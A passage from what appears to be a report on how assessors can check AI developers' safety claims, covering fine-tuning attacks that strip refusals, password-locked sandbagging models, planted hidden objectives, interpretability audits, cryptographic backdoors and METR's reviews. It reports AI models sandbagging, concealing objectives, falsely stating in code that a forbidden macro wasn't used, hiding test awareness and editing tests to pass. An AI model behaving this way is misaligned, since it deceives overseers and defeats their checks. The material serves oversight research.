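These experiments are also useful for models that attackers can only query. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from AISI, which most of the researchers could not see, on 60 of them. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might extract, which a red team's failed prompts cannot. But many of the 65 models were snapshots of the same training runs, and all came from one small model, so the result on 60 of 65 doesn't imply a 92 per cent success rate for frontier models.

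Training can remove refusals as well. In April 2026 researchers from Constellation, Brown University and other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, then a leading open-weight model. *Automated draft from LLL*, a news summary, reports that one tester cut its refusals from 100 to 5 per cent with about ten hours' work and under $500 of computing, while the model kept its core abilities. Keeping those abilities matters as much as the drop in refusals, because a model that complies but has lost its skill is of little use to a criminal. *TamperBench* (2026) therefore measures both harmfulness and general ability after an attack. It collects attacks and defences in one toolkit, which would let a supervisor run the same tests on several developers' models.

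### What a thief or an open-weight user could do

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can retrain the model. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has technical expertise, good data and at most several million dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

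They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero. They then trained one version to excel at biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking challenges. For comparison they used OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

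The biology version scored one point above o3 on one internal test and below it on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from using the browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error, and solved none of five simulated networks without hints.

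OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues argue that the release would add little danger, since another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. They did not fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. They also warn that arguing from small additions has a weakness, because a series of releases could each add a little danger and together cross the threshold.

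METR reviewed the method but did not run the training. It saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a different model, o4-mini, after similar training. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. Of METR's 17 recommendations, OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR asked for refusal rates before and after training, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of skill.

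These recommendations improved the experiment, but OpenAI told METR only that internal thresholds existed, not what score would have counted as High. Without those thresholds, an outsider can check whether the training was thorough but not whether the conclusion follows from the scores. METR's brief also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and published the result.

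*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) now treats tests of this kind as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

### When fine-tuning finds nothing

If an assessor fine-tunes a model on hacking tasks and its score barely changes, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been inadequate.

The demonstrations might be too weak or cover the wrong task, as with Llama 7B's answers and with Oak. If the model is better at the task than any available person or model, nobody can write demonstrations good enough to show its full ability. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty but works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, an assessor who samples 1,000 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success and so having nothing to reward.

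Money and time also limit what an assessor can find. An assessor with a few thousand dollars of computing can't rule out what an attacker with a million could do, and AISI's investigators missed Oak because they didn't have enough time. Wallace and colleagues had far more computing, but acknowledge that their data were limited and that better software around the model might have raised its scores. They also note that an attacker could train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A finding about released weights has to hold against later methods too, because the weights will still be available when those methods appear.

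The paper on weak supervision found that its method fails if the model can distinguish training from ordinary use, because the model can then perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. An assessor who looked only at the final test would see no improvement. The assessor should also ask for the model's scores during training, which an interface may not show by default.

An assessor can strengthen a null result by testing the method on a model with a known hidden skill. The developer could lock the skill behind a password in a copy of the model under review, then give the assessor the copy without the password. If the assessor's training recovers the skill from the copy but finds nothing in the original, the null result deserves more weight. It still wouldn't prove that the original lacks the skill, because a skill that nobody deliberately locked might be harder to recover.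 The assessor should therefore report the examples, computing power and methods used, and conclude that an attacker limited to these would probably fail to unlock the skill.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A large gain is also hard to interpret, because training can teach a model new things as well as uncover what it was hiding. In the AISI experiments, one demonstration of noughts and crosses raised most models' scores to nearly 100 per cent, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Oak did 13 points better on hacking challenges when given its password, but about 35 points better after training, so about 22 points of that gain went beyond what it had been hiding.

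The type of training doesn't by itself show whether a model has learned a new capability or revealed one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it could already do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for telling the two apart. The framework is intended to make experiments more precise, but it rests on proofs and toy models, so supervisors can't yet rely on it as a test.

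In the meantime, an assessor can look at how little training was needed. A gain of thirty points from one example suggests that the model already had the ability, unless the example reveals the answer. As a control, the assessor can train a weaker model on the same example. If it gains as much, the ability probably came from the example. The assessor can also train the model on unrelated text. Che and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for one of their attacks, and if such articles restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, the model can't have learned it from them.

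A gain in one skill after training on another is less dependable evidence that a skill was locked, because it can also occur in a benign model. One demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, and a coding example raised the benign reference model's reasoning score by 10.

The difference between an ability that fine-tuning teaches and one that it reveals matters more for some claims than for others. If a developer claims that released weights would be safe in anyone's hands, a taught ability counts against the claim as much as a revealed one, provided that an attacker could afford the same training. If the developer claims only that customers can't get dangerous help from a closed model that they can't fine-tune, a taught ability is no evidence against the claim. If the claim is that the model doesn't sandbag, only a revealed ability counts against it.

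### Re-estimating a bank's model

The closest equivalent to fine-tuning in banking is re-estimating a risk model on different data. In the home-loan example, an examiner could ask the bank to restore the missing recession years and would see the estimated default probability double. Fine-tuning and re-estimation both show how much a result depends on the data used to build the model.

Bank validators re-estimate a credit model to better measure how often borrowers default, and later defaults will show which version was closer. Fine-tuning an AI model, by contrast, changes the abilities the assessor is trying to measure, and no later record shows how much ability the original model had. A credit model also has no hidden, better estimate to uncover, so bank validators have never needed to distinguish revealing an existing ability from teaching a new one.

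In a stress test, a bank runs its risk model under severe market conditions. This changes the model's inputs but not the model itself, so it is more like searching for harmful prompts than like fine-tuning.

Banking and AI are more alike in who does the work. ECB inspectors ask the bank to do the reruns, much as OpenAI did the training for gpt-oss and METR commented on it. Inspectors may not alter anything belonging to the bank, but an AI supervisor could safely fine-tune a copy of the model because this leaves the product unchanged.

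### Developers' objections

Developers have reasons to be wary of granting this permission. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an assessor who can fine-tune a model may learn what harm it can do and how to bypass its safeguards, and could misuse or leak that knowledge. Assessors who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. The developer also needs staff to set up and supervise the access, and few may have the experience to do so.

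The objection about leaks has a precedent. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Attackers could have done far more damage with a key that let them fine-tune an unreleased model.

Charnock and colleagues reply that an interface keeps the weights with the developer, and that accounts can expire automatically, limit assessors to what their task requires and log their activity. Confidentiality agreements add a legal deterrent. To save staff time, they suggest standard terms and a single contact person. They think these measures would probably be enough and cite their use in other industries, but they report no trial with frontier models. The measures are more convincing against theft of the model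 than theft of the findings, because an assessor who has learned how to break a safeguard will still know how after the assessment ends.

The risk of misuse also depends on what the assessor creates. A copy trained to be as good as possible at hacking is dangerous for as long as it exists, even if a trusted assessor trained it. OpenAI kept its own fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private, and a developer could likewise hold an assessor's copies on its servers and delete them after the review, though nobody could then repeat the tests on them. A supervisor could also limit the permission to claims that need it. For example, a claim that dangerous knowledge is gone from the weights is weakly supported until someone has tried to train it back in. Checking whether staff monitored a training run doesn't require fine-tuning.

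## Access to weights and internal activity

White-box access goes further than permission to fine-tune because it lets the assessor study the model's weights and activations directly. This kind of access helps bank examiners a great deal, because they can see how much each input to a home-loan model, such as income, counts towards the estimate. But a frontier model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and an assessor learns almost nothing by reading them. The access is only as useful as the tools for interpreting those numbers, and researchers have recently begun to measure how much the tools help.

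### Who holds the weights and who runs the tools

Assessors have the most access when they are given a copy of the weights. They can then use any tool, repeat any experiment and keep their line of questioning private. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues gave AISI's investigators the raw weights of all five models. Those models came from openly available ones, so a leak would have done little harm, whereas a leak of a frontier model would be far more serious.

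A developer can instead keep the weights and let the assessor run tools on them, and secure methods exist for doing this. The assessor still picks the tools and inputs, but has to trust the developer to load the right model and return complete results.

The developer can also run the tools itself and report the results, much as a bank reruns its model for ECB inspectors. This discloses the least information, but the developer's staff then choose the settings and interpret the output, and with these tools either step can determine the result.

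### Probes, sparse autoencoders and gradients

The activation at one token and one layer is a list of several thousand numbers. Call the list h. A linear probe is a formula that gives h a score:

score = w · h + b

To build a probe for deception, researchers record the activations while a model writes honest and dishonest statements. They then choose the numbers w and b so that dishonest statements score high and honest ones low. Running the probe on new text takes little compute, but it detects whatever separated the two sets of examples, which may not be dishonesty.

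The team that built the models for AISI's game had seen probes react to double negatives, and exploited this by training one benign model and one sandbagging model to overuse double negatives. The probes correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators didn't trust them. Taylor and colleagues judge that relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. The rules barred the team from training models against the probes, which a dishonest developer could do.

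Even a good probe raises many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 9 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest replies. It would flag about 109 replies, of which 100 would be honest.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It rewrites each activation as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

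Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but allows only a few features to be active at once, which tends to give each feature a single recognisable meaning. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a label, such as "AI regulation". The tool won't show a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

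A newer tool describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Both receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which the tool attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm them by other means.

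Gradient-based search uses the weights to find inputs that make a model fail. It works in a loop:

1. The tester picks an output that would count as a failure, such as the opening words of an answer the model should refuse to give.
2. Software calculates how the probability of that output would change if each token of the prompt changed slightly.
3. The software uses this gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries them and keeps the best.
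4. It repeats the process with the new prompt.

A search that finds nothing may simply have got stuck, because each step looks for improvements close to the current prompt.

### The model with a planted objective

The best-known test of such tools with human auditors is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

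Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how they trained a version of this model, built from the small Claude Haiku 3.5. Training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, whatever the user wanted. To win, an auditor had to find the objective that connected these behaviors, not just notice one of them, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

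Three of the four teams found the concealed objective planted in the model, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can find such an objective, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often they would. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be consistent with any chance from about 19 to 99 per cent, using a 95 per cent interval. Four teams are also too few to compare kinds of access. Even if the team that failed had been the only one without a certain tool, there would be a one in four chance of that match by luck alone. All four teams examined the same model, so their results can't show how well their methods would work on another.

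Adding teams is difficult because experts are scarce and nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a July 2025 experiment in which AI agents played the game many times instead. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early idea, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used this game to develop them.

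Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning, but their contributions were hard to separate. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including fake Oxford documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder may have been little more than an indirect way of searching the data.

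They therefore gave a newer agent no training data to search, only a natural language autoencoder trained on generic text. It found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, against less than 3 per cent for agents without the tool, including those with a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read a description of the activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. This is the clearest evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a motive that conversation doesn't.

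It is also evidence that an assessor could easily miss one. At a 12 per cent success rate, twenty independent attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of including a success, but the assessor would then have to recognise the right answer among about 17 wrong ones. The result also depended on which layer of the model the researchers used to train the tool. Its output mentioned reward models when they used a layer just before the middle, but not when they used one two-thirds of the way through. A developer who ran only the second version could truthfully report that it had found no sign of the motive.

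### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools on many more models. AuditBench contains 56, all built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, or a habit of cheating on programming tests. Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the researchers used two methods to teach it (example conversations or documents describing it) and two to train the model not to confess (one milder, one stronger).

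The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model in each set-up, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. One gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another had the model write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2 per cent), and the third supplied the first words of the model's answer (51.6 per cent). For all three, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts.

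The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). On average, the five tools helped with only one of the four groups of models.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
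|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Individual tools sometimes did much better. One model, trained on documents, was biased against AI regulation. The agent detected this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. Yet it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent its clue.

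The winning tools use only inputs and outputs, but an assessor would need more than a customer account to run them. The assessor would need control over the raw prompt, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. Granting that control is a much smaller concession than giving access to the weights.

Some features of AuditBench also limit how far its ranking applies. Its models learned their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerged during ordinary training. It allows ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, whereas a real assessor who made nine false accusations would lose credibility. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points for the hardest group, models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. If a dangerous model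 resembled that group, none of these methods would offer much reassurance.

### Why a working tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce good evidence without improving the audit, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the auditing agent barely used the tool. For example, when it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did so in two-thirds of attempts. Having a helper model write the prompts solved much of this problem.

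Tools could also mislead the agent. Steering a model towards honesty led it to claim faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time pursuing them. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate when it only chatted with the model. At other times the agent had the right evidence but misread it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating.

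A more capable auditor might close some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the benchmark appeared. But human experts misjudge evidence too, as AISI's investigators did when they discounted their probes. If a supervisor demands white-box access but has no staff who have practised on models with known faults, the access may make its audit worse.

### What activations add to a transcript

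An assessor can often explain a model's behaviour by reading what it wrote. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to the model's activations helps further. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading names in the prompt, and edited the prompts to see which changes stopped the behaviour. AI agents then had to predict the result of each edit. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also take five readings with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

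None of the three tools improved the predictions. The readings usually included both the misleading feature and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. The readings almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. The result held for two target models and three families of predicting agents.

Most of these behaviours were simple, and anyone who could query the model could have found the answer by running the edit. Developers mainly use the tools where no such check exists. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may do better in such cases, but conclude that causal claims based on the tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

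The tools sometimes recover information that a model has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essayist's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, which leaves less room for the tool to improve accuracy on the same test. Nobody yet has a comparable measurement for hidden motives in a capable model.

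### Interpretability in Anthropic's safety assessments

Anthropic, at least, already uses these tools in decisions about releases as well as in research. Its staff used natural language autoencoders in assessing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and during the training of Opus 4.8.

In one case, Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. The transcript already showed that the statement was false, but the activations added a possible reason for it, which helps in judging whether the model made a mistake or tried to deceive.

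Interpreting a case from Opus 4.6 required more judgement. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The interpretability tool's descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how features influence an answer, confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. The researchers' interpretation is reasonable, but it is also the one more favourable to Anthropic, and an outsider would need the activations to test it.

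Supervisors may find the tool most useful for measuring how often a model recognises a test without saying so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the tool indicated that Opus 4.6 knew it was being evaluated in 26 per cent of cases, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such percentages are good only for comparisons, so an assessor can't use them as the recognition rate r in the calculation for black-box tests. In a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, because the tool sampled only 50 tokens of a long reply.

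White-box access also lets assessors change that awareness. The researchers found a direction in the activations associated with being tested and pushed the model away from it, which reduced both spoken and unspoken signs of awareness. An assessor could use this method to rerun a test of a disposition claim. If bad behaviour appeared only when the model seemed less aware of the test, the original good result would lose most of its value.

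Anthropic has also tested its assessment process as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so the result supports a claim that a model isn't openly hostile and leaves open whether it is hiding hostility.

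All these examples come from one developer, Anthropic, and so does most of the research on whether the tools work. Some of that research reflects badly on Anthropic's methods, which makes it more credible. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. A supervisor could require that comparison whenever a developer uses activations to support a safety claim.

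### Flaws that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically that even better tools can't solve these problems for some deliberately planted flaws. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last few digits of the amount requested, turns a rejection into an approval. Only someone with a secret key can work out what change to make.

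They prove two main results. The first applies to any model but hides the backdoor only from examiners who are limited to querying it. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. Without the key, such an examiner has no practical way to find even one input on which the model differs from a version without the backdoor.

The second result shows that a company can hide a backdoor even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the tampered model from one trained honestly, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

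Nobody can therefore promise that full access to a model will reveal every planted flaw. But the proof doesn't show that such flaws exist in today's language models, which are far more complicated than the models it covers. It also doesn't imply that ordinary training produces them by accident, since planting one takes a skilled and dishonest trainer. The proof concerns a flaw that stays dormant until someone uses the key. If a model misbehaves without a key, an assessor can observe that behaviour.

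Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the threat further. Many attackers can't choose a model's weights or random numbers and can only add mislabelled examples to its training data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't plant a trigger that is easy to install but impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an examiner who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists won't have any, so the proof doesn't show that an examiner could detect one.

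Supervisors should oversee training as well as inspect the trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers used in training, or that the trainer could prove it had followed the agreed procedure. Both would be expensive for a frontier model, and neither would help if the agreed procedure was unsafe.

### Which claims gain

Access to activations helps most in checking claims about a model's dispositions, because a hidden aim may leave traces inside the model that never appear in its answers. These traces are most useful as leads. If an activation suggests that a model is trying to mislead a grader, an assessor can design an experiment to test this, and a confirmed result would count heavily against the developer's claim. Finding nothing adds little support to the claim, because the tools for reading activations often missed motives that researchers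 had planted.

Access to weights also helps assessors check claims about which model is in use, and this requires no interpretability. An assessor with a copy of the weights can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with that of the model in use. The assessor can also run a set of prompts through the copy and compare the results with those from the public service, allowing for small differences between computers.

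Reading activations has so far been less useful for checking a capability ceiling than fine-tuning, which exposed Cedar in AISI's game. Direct access also lets the assessor tamper with activations and use gradients, so it is worth requesting when a mistaken ceiling could lead to many deaths.

Access to weights and internal activity helps less with checking claims about safeguards, because most attackers can only query the system. Gradients help an assessor find weaknesses in a filter if the developer also grants access to the filter's weights, and they matter more if someone might steal those weights.

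Access to weights and internal activity adds almost nothing to a supervisor's ability to check process claims. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, researchers suspected from its activations that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They confirmed this by finding the examples in the training data. They could not have learned from the activations whether anyone was monitoring the training run at the time.

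## Training data, documents and staff

A finished model contains few traces of how its developer built it, so an examiner checking a claim about its development has to read what staff wrote down at the time or ask them what they did. Internal records also help the examiner check claims about the model itself, because they can change how the examiner interprets a test score.

### Questions the finished model cannot settle

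A high score is weaker evidence of ability if the model saw the test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model could solve half the questions on a test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of them. It will score 65 per cent (all of the memorised questions plus half of the rest). An assessor with only the model might get it to reproduce a question word for word, which would be strong evidence of contamination, but a model that reproduces none may still have learned the answers. An assessor with the training data can search for the questions, drop those that appear and score the rest, though a search for exact matches would miss paraphrases and translations.

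Contamination of a capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, so a claimed capability ceiling errs on the side of caution. Contamination favours the developer on a test of good behaviour, because it makes the model look safer than it is. A developer can also train on material that resembles a test without containing it. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that the tasks behind one of METR's best-known measurements have public descriptions, so a developer could make or buy training data for those skills. The developer's data records and purchase orders would show whether it had.

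Training records also show what behaviour the developer rewarded. A grader might give full marks to any program that passes its tests, even if the model edited the tests to make it pass. Someone testing the finished model may see it cheat, but won't know whether training taught it to, or whether the next model will learn to cheat from the same grader. The records also help an assessor judge how far to trust a model's visible chain of thought. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the model may have learned to leave it out of what it writes.

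When a test's results vary between runs, developers can report only the favourable ones. A model that passes a safety test only 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). If the developer publishes only a passing run, supervisors need a complete list of the runs to see the failures.

Records can also show how long a safeguard was missing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. A tester might have found the gap by querying the system, but would have needed the company's records to learn how long it had lasted.

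### What banks must write down

Bank examiners expect a model's documentation to let a competent outsider follow what its builders did. The American guidance of 2011 asked for enough detail that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails.

The European standard for banks is that a model can be replicated from its documents. Replicating a frontier model is too expensive, but an examiner could apply a cheaper test by picking one number from a developer's safety report and asking staff to trace it back to the transcripts, the grader, the settings and the exact version of the model. If they can't, the examiner has only the developer's word for the number. The developer's documents should also record which tests staff abandoned, who approved the release and what evidence that person had.

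Good documents can still describe bad data, so ECB inspectors checked data controls in every credit investigation. An examiner can find errors in a loan database by comparing a sample of entries with the original contracts, and find omissions by starting from the contracts and looking for them in the database. An AI examiner could likewise trace a sample of training examples to their sources, and search the training data for documents the developer says it filtered out.

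Banks often buy models whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. Under SR 26-2, the American guidance of April 2026, a bank should validate a purchased model even when the vendor withholds code or data. The guidance isn't enforceable, but AI supervisors could adopt the same principle. A developer may have a good reason to withhold evidence, but that doesn't make its claim any better supported. An unconvinced bank can refuse to buy the model, but the public can't opt out of the risks from a model that a developer uses internally.

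### METR's reviews in 2025 and early 2026

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that nobody had asked them to take. METR assessed this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the argument, a draft critique by Anthropic staff and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent the company a checklist asking it to confirm assumptions the argument depended on, and followed up in writing and in interviews.

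METR asked Anthropic about its models' history, including a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early snapshots and what they had done about it. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, whether training could have made the chain of thought less revealing, and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. A bank examiner would recognise this as effective challenge. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident that it would notice misaligned behaviour, since a model might act on a bad goal without stating it in its reasoning.

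The review depended on Anthropic answering honestly, and METR admitted that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. The review therefore falls short of the two assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues reserve for audits that can detect deliberate deception. It is still useful against the more ordinary danger that a company has deceived itself.

METR's next findings, in May 2026, were harsher. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and METR replied that the evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. A single miscounted answer matters in a small survey, and nobody could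 have found this error by testing the model.

The company's records had not supported the conclusion that the risk was very low, but METR still agreed with it because its own evaluations had since given further evidence that the model couldn't do such work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

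### The assessment of research acceleration

If AI speeds up AI development, each model could help produce its successor sooner, leaving less time to find problems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI had sped up this work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the examination took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews.

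Anthropic gave METR measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, figures for the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

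*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to test the unreleased models. This was sensible, because the question was how fast a series of models had improved over several years, and testing the newest one would have added only one data point.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

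Anyone can plot the scores of released models, but the internal records also included models that customers never saw. METR could place these on the same timeline by using the date on which most employees first had access to each model. Mowshowitz notes that the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also made it much harder to argue, as a sceptic could from released models alone, that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

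The estimate is less precise than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' training records would help to decide between these explanations, but METR was working at only one company.

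The scores also came from Anthropic, and METR could not check them by rerunning a sample of the benchmarks because it had no access to the unreleased models. The records suited the question better than model access would have, but limited model access would have made them easier to trust. METR (2026) had both records and model access for an earlier evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access.

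### What staff can and cannot tell an examiner

METR's interviews helped to explain the numbers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR couldn't use benchmark scores to distinguish between these explanations, so it needed to interview people who had seen the work change.

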